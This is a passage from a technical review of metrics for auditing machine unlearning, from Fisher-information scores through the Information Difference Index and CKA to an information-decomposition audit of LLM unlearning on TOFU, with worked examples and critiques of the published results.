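The efficacy score's formula uses the recorded labels, while the Fisher matrix averages over labels drawn from the model. Machine-learning researchers call the version with recorded labels the empirical Fisher. Becker and Liebig cite *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) for their approximation, but that paper warns that the empirical version is considerably less useful than the Fisher matrix it replaces. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) call the name a "fateful historical misnomer" and explain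 that the empirical Fisher isn't a sampling estimate of the Fisher matrix, because its labels come from the data. The empirical Fisher goes to zero when a model fits every training record perfectly.

Correcting the approximation would make the efficacy score move in the wrong direction for the mislabelled picture. The true Fisher trace is $p(1-p)\|x\|^2$, which falls from 0.025 to 0.00019 when the company retrains. Its reciprocal therefore rises from 40 to about 5,400, as if retraining had exposed the picture. This happens because both models are confident, one that the picture shows a chair and the other that it shows a cat, and the true Fisher trace does not depend on which of them agrees with the record.

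The score also depends on how the weights are scaled. Becker and Liebig used networks with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Dividing one layer's weights and biases by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output of such a network the same. But the gradients for the first of these layers become ten times as large, so their contribution to the trace grows a hundredfold. A company could therefore lower its score by rescaling its weights, without removing any information.

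### The experiments

Becker and Liebig trained 40 small networks, half on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and half on CIFAR-10, using 100 images per class. They deleted between 1% and 100% of one class in three ways: retraining, Golatkar and colleagues' Fisher forgetting, and amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts the recorded training update for every batch that contained a deleted image. They hypothesized that forgetting always lowers the score and that a lower score always means a less successful membership inference attack.

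They rejected both. Amnesiac unlearning lowered the score at first, but the score rose again as they deleted more images, even though the attacks became less successful. They explain that subtracting so many updates moves the network back toward its untrained state. Deleting a whole class also reduced the network's accuracy on the remaining MNIST digits to 13%. The zero-weight model shows why such a network can score higher than a retrained one.

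When they deleted a single image, even retraining left the score almost unchanged. The retrained MNIST networks still classified that image correctly, just as the logistic regression correctly classifies an ordinary cat. Scores for single images also ranged from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{13}$, so an auditor has no sensible threshold to apply. Fisher forgetting lowered the score slightly, but the networks still recognised every deleted digit.

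Becker and Liebig nevertheless considered the score promising for methods that try to match a retrained model, but Jeon and colleagues described the results as "inconsistent with theoretical intuition". Their judgement seems right, and the logistic regression suggests that the formula is at fault, rather than an unlucky choice of experiments.

### Information about the weights and information about the data

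Much of the confusion comes from two meanings of "Fisher information". The matrix behind the efficacy score contains derivatives with respect to the weights, so it has one row per weight and describes how precisely a set of records would determine them. Leakage concerns the information the weights carry about the data, which is how precisely someone could work out a record from the published model.

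Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021), in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information*, measure this by differentiating with respect to the data. Let $p(h \mid D)$ be the probability density with which randomised training on dataset $D$ produces the model $h$. Their matrix is

$$\mathcal{I}_h(D) = -\mathbb{E}_h\big[\nabla_D^2 \log p(h \mid D)\big],$$

and the Fisher information loss $\eta$ is the square root of its largest singular value. By the Cramér–Rao bound, a classical result in statistics, any unbiased estimate of a value in the data has a variance of at least $1/\eta^2$. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average out to zero. When a company adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the trained weights, $\eta = \|J\|/\sigma$, where the matrix $J$ contains the rates at which the weights change as the data change.

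Changing one of the 100 numbers by 1 moves their published mean by 0.01. With noise of 0.05, $\eta$ is 0.2, so an attacker's unbiased estimate of any one number has a standard deviation of at least 5. An attacker who knows the other 99 numbers reaches this minimum by multiplying the published mean by 100 and subtracting their sum. With noise of 0.5, the standard deviation of that attacker's estimate is 50.

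Hannun and colleagues computed $\eta$ for individual records in linear and logistic regression and found that unusual images leaked the most. Some records with small gradients also had a high $\eta$, so scores based on gradients can be misleading. They also tried to infer a gene variant from a model that predicted patients' warfarin doses. Adding enough noise to bring the average $\eta$ to about 0.001 protected the variant from both of their attacks, with little loss of accuracy.

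*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer and colleagues, 2022) extended the measure to neural networks by adding up the leakage from each step of training with noisy gradients. This requires second derivatives at every step, so an auditor can't reconstruct the total from the final weights. The measure also requires noise, because if training and unlearning are deterministic, $\sigma$ is zero and the formula gives no finite value.

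Restricting the attacker to unbiased estimates is a serious weakness, because real attackers know what images usually look like, and that makes their estimates biased. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the lower bound on the mean squared error exceeded 1 for every image. Guessing mid-grey for every pixel, without looking at the model, never gives an error above 0.25. When Guo and colleagues ran a reconstruction attack on models with very little noise, the measure ranked the images well, as the attack recovered those with the highest leakage perfectly and failed on those with the lowest. However, the error on some images was smaller than the bound allows, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the attack's bias, so the bound is not a guarantee against such attacks.

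### How much did one record change the weights?

Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information*, compare the weights $w$ from training on all the data with the weights $w_{-i}$ from training without record $i$. With noise of covariance $\Sigma$ added to both, their measure is Golatkar and colleagues' Gaussian bound for one deleted record, with no correction to the weights:

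$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-w_{-i})^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(w-w_{-i}).$$

The result is in nats, unlike the efficacy score. A second version measures the change in the model's predictions and replaces $\Sigma^{-1}$ with the Fisher matrix. The matrix is used only to convert a change in the weights into an approximate change in the outputs.

The measure needs $w_{-i}$, and therefore a retrained model for each record. Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid this retraining by approximating the network as linear in its weights, which lets them calculate the effect of removing a record. For a pretrained ResNet-50 without regularisation, the estimated changes in the weights had a correlation of 0.97 with the changes from actual retraining. For a small convolutional network trained from scratch, the correlation was 0.19 for changes in the weights and 0.03 for changes in the predictions.

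The approximation worked well enough on pretrained networks to show that mislabelled images carry more unique information on average. But adding up the unique information in individual records doesn't give the total for the group. If a training set contains two copies of a photograph, removing one may barely change the model, even though removing both may change it a great deal. An auditor therefore has to measure the forget set as a group. Even then, the result is a measure of how much the original model learned from those records, not how much remains after unlearning.

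The logistic regression allows a direct comparison. The figures below assume that the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 1, and that the attacker knows the labels, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

| Measure | Mislabelled picture | Ordinary picture |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy score, original model | 3,050 | 22.1 million |
| Efficacy score, retrained without the picture | 0.5 | 21.7 million |
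| Fisher information loss | 12.3 | 0.17 |
| Smooth unique information | 82 nats | 0.00008 nats |

Fisher information loss and smooth unique information both identify the mislabelled picture as the one the model depends on. The efficacy score of the original model puts the two pictures in the opposite order. (If the attacker had to estimate the labels too, as continuous numbers, the Fisher information losses would be 72 and 59, because changing any label shifts these lightly regularised weights considerably.)

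### What later researchers did with these measures

Fisher information has not become a standard way of auditing unlearning. In *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, Gu, He and Chen (2025) list it among the ways to estimate the risk to a single record, but they use the success rates of membership inference attacks because these relate directly to differential privacy. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) also addresses reconstruction attacks, but bounds the attacker's success with Fano's inequality, which relates mutual information to the probability of guessing correctly among many possibilities.

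*Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) applies the same idea to models that several parties train together without pooling their data. It derives a "Target Information Score" from the Fisher information about whether the target data took part in training. As in Hannun and colleagues' measure, the information is about the data, but the calculation keeps only the diagonal of a matrix of second derivatives.

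Other evaluators still use the retrained reference model that the efficacy score was meant to replace. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing image unlearning, compares the weights, outputs, accuracy and loss of the unlearned model with those of a retrained one. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) describes a shift toward examining internal features.

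## What do a model's internal features still say about the deleted data?

Jeon and colleagues' deliberately shallow method left a model's internal features unchanged. They also proposed a measure that would detect such a method, the Information Difference Index, which is based on how well a classifier can use a network's features to pick out the deleted data. It compares the unlearned model with both the original model and the retrained reference.

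### Changing only the final layer

Jeon and colleagues tested the shallow method on ResNet-18 by deleting all the images of one CIFAR-10 class. They divide the network into an encoder, which computes the features, and a head, a single layer that turns the last features into a score for each class. The shallow method retrains only the head, which made it 30 to 60 times faster than the five published methods they compared it with.

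The result passed the usual output tests. The network misclassified every image of the deleted class, as the retrained reference does, and its test accuracy was 0.42 percentage points below the reference's. For the membership inference test, the researchers trained a predictor to tell retained training images from unseen ones by the entropy of the network's outputs. It classified 91.5% of the deleted images as training data for the original model, 10.6% for the reference and 2.1% for the shallow method. The shallow method did not match the reference closely, but its gap of 8.6 points was smaller than those of the five published methods, which ranged from 9.1 to 14.7 points.

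To find out what the encoders could still do, the researchers gave every network a new, random head and trained only that head on 2% of the full training set. That is about 1,000 images, of which roughly 100 show the deleted class. With the retrained reference's encoder, the new head recognised at most 41% of unseen images of the class. With the encoders from three published methods it recognised over 82%:

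- fine-tuning with random labels on the forget set
- SalUn, which also uses random labels but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set
- Bad-T, which trains the network to copy a deliberately bad teacher on the forget set

Someone with the weights and a hundred labelled pictures could therefore restore most of the deleted class in these models. The reference had never trained on the class, but the features it learned from the other nine classes were good enough to reach 41%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

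### Estimating the information at each layer

The index begins with a binary forget label $Y$, which is 1 for images in the forget set and 0 for those in the retain set. For each layer $\ell$, Jeon and colleagues estimate $I(Z_\ell;Y)$, the mutual information between $Y$ and the layer's features $Z_\ell$. Calculating this directly is infeasible for features with thousands of dimensions, so they use InfoNCE, a training objective that rewards a network for matching pairs that belong together.

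InfoNCE needs two trainable functions, known as critics. The critic $f$ turns an image's features into a short vector, and the critic $g$ holds one vector for each of the two labels. The dot product of the two vectors is a score for how well the features fit the label. For a batch of $K$ images, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp\big(f(Z^{(k)})\cdot g(Y^{(k)})\big)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k'=1}^{K}\exp\big(f(Z^{(k)})\cdot g(Y^{(k')})\big)}.$$

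The numerator is the fit between an image's features and its own label, and the denominator is the average fit between those features and every label in the batch. If the features contain no information about the labels, all labels fit equally well, every fraction is 1, and the total is zero. Training adjusts $f$ and $g$ to maximize $\mathcal{L}$, and the maximum is the estimate.

With only two labels, the formula reduces to something more familiar. Weight each label's exponentiated score by how common that label is in the batch, and the scores become a classifier's probabilities $q(y \mid z)$. Then

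$$\mathcal{L} = H(Y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{1}{q(Y^{(k)} \mid Z^{(k)})},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the batch's labels. The estimate is therefore the uncertainty about the label minus the average log loss of a classifier that guesses the label from the features. If one image in ten belongs to the forget set, the label's entropy is 0.47 bits. A perfect classifier has no loss, so the estimate is 0.47 bits. A classifier that always answers "10%" has a loss of 0.47 bits, and the estimate is zero. A better classifier might find more, so strictly the estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information.

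Jeon and colleagues support their use of InfoNCE by noting that all their estimates fell between zero and the label's entropy. This is weak support, because log loss is never negative, so the estimates cannot exceed the entropy however poor the critics are.

The critic $f$ has to suit the layer, because early features are close to raw pixels and need much more processing than late features before they reveal what an image shows. Jeon and colleagues therefore build $f$ from the network itself. To measure layer $\ell$, they freeze everything up to that layer, reset all the later layers of the encoder to random weights, and add one linear layer to produce a vector of the right size. They then train the reset layers and the new linear layer on the InfoNCE objective. This makes $f$ deep for an early layer and linear for the last, and the same method works for any architecture.

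### From layers to a single score

The index adds up, over the layers, how much more information the unlearned model has than the retrained reference. It then divides by the same sum for the original model. With superscripts $u$, $r$ and $o$ for the unlearned model, the reference and the original,

$$\mathrm{IDI} = \frac{\sum_{\ell}\big(I(Z_\ell^{(u)};Y)-I(Z_\ell^{(r)};Y)\big)}{\sum_{\ell}\big(I(Z_\ell^{(o)};Y)-I(Z_\ell^{(r)};Y)\big)}.$$

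The division cancels the units, so bits and nats give the same score. The values below are invented and given in bits, for a three-layer network and a forget set containing a tenth of the data.

| Network | Early layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Sum of differences from the reference | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Retrained reference | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
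| Unlearned model A | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Unlearned model B | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Unlearned model C | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

Model A still has three quarters of the extra information the original model gained from training on the forget set. Any method that leaves the encoder unchanged, like the shallow one, scores exactly 1. Model B has a negative score because its features contain less information about the label than the reference model's do. Jeon and colleagues call this over-unlearning, and a company that aims to imitate retraining should count it as an error too.

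Model C scores a perfect 0 because its middle layer is 0.03 bits above the reference and its last layer is 0.03 bits below it, and the two differences cancel. An auditor should therefore look at the values for each layer as well as the total.

The early layer contributes nothing in this example. Jeon and colleagues found the same in real networks, where the original model and the reference differed noticeably only in the later layers. In practice, they sum over only the last two blocks of layers in ResNet-18 and the last three in the larger ResNet-50. This takes under five minutes for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, not counting the time to train the reference.

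### Scores for published methods

Jeon and colleagues scored their method and more than ten others on two deletion tasks. One removed a single CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18, and the other removed five of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset, from ResNet-50. "Flagged" is the share of deleted images that the membership inference test classified as training data, and the best result is the one closest to the reference.

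| Method | CIFAR-10, flagged | CIFAR-10, index | ImageNet, flagged | ImageNet, index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 10.6% | 0 | 9.4% | 0 |
| Changing only the final layer | 2.1% | 1.000 | 7.1% | 1.000 |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 0.830 | 0.2% | 1.002 |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 0.936 | 0.5% | 0.343 |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 0.2% | 0.671 | 8.2% | 0.102 |
| Fine-tuning the last 5 layers | 0.0% | 0.675 | 10.2% | 0.701 |
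| Retraining the last 10 layers | 15.2% | −0.349 | 16.7% | −0.051 |
| SCRUB | 19.7% | −0.056 | 7.4% | 0.517 |
| COLA | 12.6% | 0.010 | 10.0% | 0.040 |

SCRUB trains the network to match the original model's outputs on retained images and to diverge from them on deleted ones. COLA is Jeon and colleagues' own method.

On ImageNet, fine-tuning the last five layers came within a point of the reference on the membership test, but the features kept 70% of the extra information, according to the index. On CIFAR-10, the membership attack flagged about 11% of the images for the reference and almost none for the random-label and SalUn models. A successful method should match the reference's rate, so these results suggest that both methods went too far, but the index shows that their encoders had barely changed.

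A damaged network loses information about everything, including the forget set, so Jeon and colleagues warn against using the index alone. On ImageNet, retraining the last ten layers gave a nearly perfect index of −0.051, but the network's test accuracy was only 65.8%, compared with 75.9% for the reference.

Repeated runs of the same method usually gave similar scores, but changing the architecture could reverse them. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.671 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and −0.871 with a vision transformer. On ImageNet, it scored higher with the transformer (0.937) than with ResNet-50 (0.102). A method's good score on one network is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another.

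Scores can also exceed 1, which means the deleted classes are easier to pick out than before unlearning. This happened with six of the eleven other methods the researchers tested when they deleted 20 of CIFAR-100's classes at once. The method that gives deleted images random labels scored 1.207, possibly because it trains the network to treat those images differently from all others.

COLA scored best on the index in both columns of the table, as expected, since Jeon and colleagues designed it to change what the index measures. It trains the encoder to pull retained images of the same class into tight clusters, so that the features of deleted images collapse into them, then fine-tunes the whole network on the retain set. Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, tested COLA on a harder task, deleting 100 ImageNet classes from ResNet-50. It scored 0.867, the worst of the ten methods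 they compared, while their own method scored best, at 0.051. Differences in tuning may explain some of COLA's poor result, but a method's score in its inventors' own table clearly doesn't reliably predict how it will do elsewhere.

### Recognising a class and remembering a photograph

If the deleted class is "horse", the forget label is 1 for every picture of a horse and 0 for everything else, so the index measures how well a classifier can separate horses from other things using the network's features. Photographs of horses that none of the networks trained on should give much the same result as the deleted ones. A high score indicates that the unlearned model kept an ability it acquired from the forget set, but not whether a particular horse photograph was in the training data.

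Another experiment by Jeon and colleagues shows how easily the two are confused. They ran a membership inference attack that uses a network's internal features. When applied to the retrained reference on CIFAR-10, it picked out 94.9% of the deleted images. The reference had trained on none of those images, so the attack cannot have been detecting membership and was presumably detecting the class.

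They also scored an untrained network with random weights. It got −1.281 on CIFAR-10 and −2.955 on CIFAR-100, which they regard as evidence that the index works, since such a network has learned nothing. The scores also show how much of a class's separability comes from other data. The retrained reference scores 56% of the way from the untrained network to the original model on CIFAR-10, and 75% on CIFAR-100, without having seen any images of the deleted class.

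Whether separability is the right measure depends on the deletion request. In a face classifier with one class per person, someone who asks for all their pictures to be deleted may object to the model's ability to recognise them, and the index is relevant to that objection. It does not address the concern of someone who withdraws a few photographs from a large class.

### Deleting randomly chosen images

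Most deletion requests do not correspond to a class. Jeon and colleagues explain that the binary label is inadequate when the forget set is a random selection of images from every class. The original model trained on both the forget set and the retain set, so its features should hardly distinguish them. The retrained reference trained only on the retain set, so its features might distinguish them better. The denominator of the index could then be close to zero or even negative.

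For this case, Jeon and colleagues replace the forget label with the image's ordinary class label, such as "horse" or "truck", and use only the images in the forget set. The original model learned these images together with their labels, so its features should predict the labels better than the reference's do. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

They tested this variant by deleting 500 images from each CIFAR-10 class. Changing only the final layer again scored 1.000, while training in reverse on the forget set scored 0.924 and SalUn scored 0.861. Fine-tuning on the retain set scored −0.069, and a version of COLA adapted to random samples scored 0.024. The membership test did badly here, flagging 75.1% of the deleted images as training data for the retrained reference, which had trained on none of them. Random labels scored 0.084, close to the ideal, but the membership test flagged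 only 22.5% of the images for that model. Its outputs on the deleted images were therefore very different from the reference's, which the index did not reflect because the model's features looked almost right.

This variant is closer to measuring what the network learned from particular samples, but only for all of them together. The reference classified 96% of the deleted images correctly anyway, so most of them probably add little to the difference between the two networks. If the forget set is a single photograph, its class label has only one possible value, so entropy and mutual information are zero in every network and the index is 0 divided by 0. The same happens with Golatkar and colleagues' 100 photographs of one celebrity, because they all have the same label.

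### Comparing features by distance

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* proposes comparing the features themselves, with no labels and no classifier to train. Its measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), feeds the same $N$ images to two networks. For each network, it records how similar the features of every pair of images are, which gives an $N \times N$ matrix. After centring the matrices to remove the effect of the average features, it calculates how closely they agree:

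$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle \tilde K, \tilde L\rangle}{\|\tilde K\|\,\|\tilde L\|},$$

where $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the centred matrices, the numerator adds up the products of their matching entries, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the two networks arrange the images in the same way, even if they use different neurons to do it, and 0 if their arrangements are unrelated.

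The researchers deleted 100 random ImageNet classes from ResNet-50 and compared each unlearned model with the original model and the retrained reference. Every method left the features closer to the original than to the reference. A few, including random labels and SalUn, produced features that resembled neither, because they had badly damaged the encoder. The calculation is fast, taking about 21 seconds on one of the smaller datasets in the study.

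However, the original model and the reference were already 88% similar, which leaves little room to tell good unlearning from no unlearning. The researchers attribute this to the remaining 900 classes, many of which are similar to the deleted ones. They recommend deleting classes that resemble those in the dataset used for the comparison, so that retraining changes the features more. They also concede that the measure is not sensitive enough to detect the removal of a single image.

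Distance from the original model is also a poor indicator of what information has been removed. Suppose a network has one feature, which is +1 for cats and −1 for chairs. An unlearning method keeps this feature and adds a second, which is +1 for indoor pictures and −1 for outdoor ones. On four pictures, one for each combination, the CKA between the old and new features is 0.71. The features have changed considerably, but they still separate cats from chairs perfectly.

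Lee and colleagues computed both measures for the same networks, and the results often conflict. CKA appears here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Network | Similarity to the original (CKA) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 1.000 |
| Retrained reference | 86.2 | 0 |
| COLA | 89.3 | 0.867 |
| SCRUB | 52.6 | 0.702 |
| Random labels | 3.4 | 0.508 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 38.7 | 0.051 |

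Random labels changed the features almost completely and reduced accuracy on the retained classes to 9.6%, but a classifier could still find about half of the extra information about the deleted classes. The similarity between COLA's features and the original model's is almost the same as for the reference model, although COLA's index is close to that of a model with nothing removed. Lee and colleagues treat lower similarity as better, which is hard to reconcile with using retraining as the standard. Their own method moved the features much further from the original than retraining did.

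Whether such differences matter if the outputs already agree is a question that Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, answer with a short proof. Suppose an unlearned model and a retrained one give identical outputs on $N$ images, and someone then trains each model's final layer for one step on image $i$. The step changes the output for image $j$ in proportion to the dot product of the two images' features. If those dot products differ between the models, the outputs no longer match. Adding up the squared disagreements over every choice of $i$, and adjusting for the size of each step, gives exactly

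$$\big\|\Phi_r\Phi_r^{T}-\Phi_u\Phi_u^{T}\big\|^2,$$

where each row of $\Phi_r$ and $\Phi_u$ contains one image's features in the retrained and unlearned models. These products are the same similarity matrices that CKA compares, before centring. A mismatch that no output test can detect today can therefore appear as soon as someone continues training the model.

Dolgova and colleagues also prove that retraining sometimes produces features that the original model never had, which a method that only erases features cannot reproduce. In their example, an easy shortcut predicts the label in every record. A subtler pattern also predicts it in most records, but the pattern is reversed in a small group whose values are large enough to cancel it out overall. The original model learns only the shortcut. A model retrained without that group, however small the group is, relies on the subtler pattern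 instead.

They therefore measure separately which of the retrained model's features are missing and which features are present but should not be. They tested eight unlearning methods on a small vision transformer with a fifth of CIFAR-100 deleted, and checked for missing features on photographs of flowers. The original model, with no unlearning, had a discrepancy of 0.049. All eight methods scored worse, from 0.050 to 0.160. A new classifier trained on frozen features recognised 90.3% of the flowers using features from the retrained model, 89.7% using those from the original, and 75.5% using those from the worst unlearned model.

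A missing feature makes a model less useful and different from the reference, but by itself it reveals nothing about the deleted data. Missing and leftover features both lower the CKA similarity score, so an auditor looking for leaks needs to know which kind lowered the score.

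## How can removed information be told apart from information that remains?

A model's features can change a great deal without losing any information about the deleted data, so the size of the change doesn't show how much was lost. The difference in mutual information before and after unlearning doesn't reliably show this either. Suppose the original model's features contain 0.8 bits about which inputs belong to the forget set, and the unlearned model's features contain 0.5 bits. The procedure may have removed 0.3 bits, or it may have removed 0.4 bits and added 0.1 bits of its own, for example by treating the deleted records differently from all others. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) tries to separate these cases with partial information decomposition, a method for working out how several sources share information about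 one target.

### Splitting the information into four parts

The target is the forget label $Y$, as in Jeon and colleagues' index. The sources are $Z_o$ and $Z_u$, the features that the original and unlearned models, respectively, produce for the same input.

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, explain the idea with two letters. If both letters contain the same message, the reader needs only one of them, and the information is redundant. If one letter is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, the reader needs both, and the information is synergistic. Anything that the reader can learn from only one of the letters is unique to that letter. For the two models, this gives three identities:

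$$I(Y;Z_o,Z_u) = I_{\text{uniq}}^{o} + I_{\text{uniq}}^{u} + I_{\text{red}} + I_{\text{syn}}$$

$$I(Y;Z_o) = I_{\text{uniq}}^{o} + I_{\text{red}}$$

$$I(Y;Z_u) = I_{\text{uniq}}^{u} + I_{\text{red}}$$

Goel and colleagues interpret $I_{\text{uniq}}^{o}$, the information found only in the original model, as what unlearning removed, and the redundant information $I_{\text{red}}$ as what remains, which they call "residual knowledge". This differs from residual information, which counts only what exceeds the retrained reference. $I_{\text{uniq}}^{u}$ is information that the unlearning procedure added. Only someone with both models, such as a customer who kept a copy of the original, can use the synergistic part.

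There are four unknown parts and only three equations. In the example with 0.8 and 0.5 bits, suppose the two models together provide 0.9 bits. If no part is negative, the redundancy can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5 bits, and the amount removed anywhere from 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Researchers therefore have to define one of the parts separately, usually the redundancy. They have proposed at least 19 approaches since 2010, and Liardi and colleagues report no consensus on which is best. Some of the properties people want from a definition are incompatible with each other.

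The choice of definition can matter even in simple cases. Suppose a label is 1 when two fair coins both land heads and 0 otherwise. Each coin alone provides 0.311 bits of information about the label, and the redundancy can be anywhere between 0 and 0.311 bits, depending on the definition.

### Two probes forced to agree

Goel and colleagues use a definition and an estimator from Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant Information Neural Estimation*. They train two logistic regressions to predict the forget label, one from each model's final-layer features. Training minimises

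$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[H_{f_o}(Y \mid Z_o) + H_{f_u}(Y \mid Z_u)\big] + \beta\,D(f_o,f_u),$$

where $H_{f_o}$ and $H_{f_u}$ are the average log losses of the two probes, $D$ is the average difference between their predictions, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for disagreeing. The estimate of the redundancy is the entropy of the label minus the average of the two log losses. Because the probes have to agree, the original model's probe can't use information that the other probe is unable to find in the unlearned model.

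Suppose half of all inputs belong to the forget set, and the original model's features identify every one of them. After unlearning, half of the forget-set inputs are still recognisable, and the others look just like retained ones. If the original model's probe can distinguish these two groups, then it and the unlearned model's probe can both assign a probability of 1 to deletion for the recognisable quarter of all inputs and one third for the rest. That leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty about the label. Of the original 1 bit of information, 0.31 bits therefore remain, and the procedure removed 0.69 bits.

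Features from two real models never match perfectly, so the result depends on how strictly the penalty enforces agreement. If $\beta$ is zero, the probes train independently, and the estimate is the average of their separate results. For models with 0.8 and 0.5 bits, that would be 0.65 bits, more than the unlearned model contains. Kleinman and colleagues found that if $\beta$ is very high from the start, the probes may give the same constant answer for every input, which makes the estimate zero. They therefore raise $\beta$ slowly during training, to 50 in most of their experiments.

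Kleinman and colleagues test a case in which two sources match except for an occasional flipped bit. The strict definition requires both probes to agree perfectly, which they can do here only by giving a constant answer, so it yields 0 bits. The estimator, with $\beta$ at 15, yields 0.984 bits, close to the 0.99 they consider correct. This answer is more sensible, but it shows that relaxing the constraint can raise the estimate by almost a full bit. Goel and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds on the redundancy, but this is not guaranteed when the constraint is relaxed, and their paper does not give the $\beta$ they used.

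### Bit counts on TOFU

The main experiments use Llama (8 billion parameters), Gemma (9 billion) and Qwen (7 billion), with TOFU's 200 invented authors as training data. The researchers compared five unlearning methods:

- gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the forget set
- gradient difference, which does the same while training normally on the retain set
- NPO, which trains the model to treat the forget set's answers as undesirable
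- SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO that adjusts for the length of the answer
- RMU, which pushes the model's features for forget-set inputs toward random targets

Forget quality, TOFU's usual score, measures how closely a model's outputs resemble those of the retrained reference. Removed and remaining information are in bits.

| Method | Forget quality, Llama | Removed, Llama | Remaining, Llama | Remaining, Gemma | Remaining, Qwen |
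|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The five methods ranked in the same order by remaining information for all three models. The order was also the same on smaller versions of Llama and Gemma, and on MUSE, a benchmark that uses BBC news articles and material about Harry Potter.

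Goel and colleagues conclude that forget quality can give a false sense of privacy. The Llama results offer only limited support for this, since the two measures rank the methods almost identically. The measures conflict more clearly on Gemma, where RMU has a worse forget quality than NPO (0.56 versus 0.73) even though it leaves less than a third as much information.

All these figures measure information about the forget label. A remaining 0.41 bits helps someone tell whether a question is about a deleted author, but it does not measure whether the model still knows the answer. The remaining information also excludes anything the unlearning procedure added. An attacker who has only the unlearned model can also use this added information, $I_{\text{uniq}}^{u}$, but the paper reports no figures for it. This omission could matter for RMU in particular, because features pushed toward random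 targets might be easy to recognise.

### Sums that should be equal

The removed and remaining information must add up to $I(Y;Z_o)$, the information in the original model's features. All five methods start from the same original model and use the same label, so their sums should be equal, but for Llama they are 0.63 bits for gradient ascent, 0.67 for gradient difference, 0.74 for NPO, 0.81 for SimNPO and 0.89 for RMU.

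Random error is an unlikely explanation, because RMU has the largest sum in all eight such sets of results that Goel and colleagues report, which cover different models, sizes and benchmarks. Its sum is between 0.21 and 0.36 bits larger than that of gradient ascent.

Whatever the true total for Llama is, the sum for at least one method must be wrong by 0.13 bits or more, which is more than all the information that remained after RMU. The identity also applies to differences between methods. RMU left 0.33 bits less than gradient ascent, so it should have removed 0.33 bits more, but the table shows that it removed 0.59 bits more.

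The paper explains only that the removed information follows from the identities. If the researchers had subtracted each remaining amount from one shared estimate of the total, the removed and remaining amounts would have added up to the same sum for every method. They may have estimated the total again for each method, or subtracted $I(Y;Z_u)$ from the joint information, which gives the removed information plus the synergy. In that second case, the sums would differ between methods whenever the synergy did.

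The values in the remaining-information column are probably the more trustworthy ones, because the estimator produces them directly. They rank the methods consistently, which is useful evidence about which methods leave more information behind. But the individual values are not reliable enough for a regulator to set a limit, such as requiring companies to leave less than 0.1 bits.

### Why is the retrained reference so close to zero?

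Goel and colleagues present the reference's 0.002 bits as confirmation that their measure works. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, however, the retrained reference's features still partly revealed the deleted class, and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports the same for linear probes. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a linear probe on the retrained model identified 45.1% of the deleted class's images on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.2% on the original model. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) therefore proposes retraining several models with different seeds and checking, at each layer, whether the unlearned model's probe score falls within the range of their scores.

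It is puzzling that the retrained reference model scores near zero on TOFU while the original model scores high. The reference might well score lower on TOFU because deleting some invented authors is different from deleting a class of images, but that doesn't explain the gap. In the paper's worked examples, the inputs outside the forget set are questions about retained authors. The original model was trained on both groups in the same way, so if a probe can separate them using its features, the probe is presumably picking up on names and subjects, which the retrained model also receives as input. The retrained model was also trained on only one of the groups, which should make them easier to tell apart.

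The numbers would make sense if the comparison questions came from text that neither model had trained on, because the original model would then have trained on only the deleted authors, of the two groups, and the retrained model on neither. Goel and colleagues do not describe such a design, and without it the 0.002 bits is weak support for their measure.

### Does the remaining information predict recovery?

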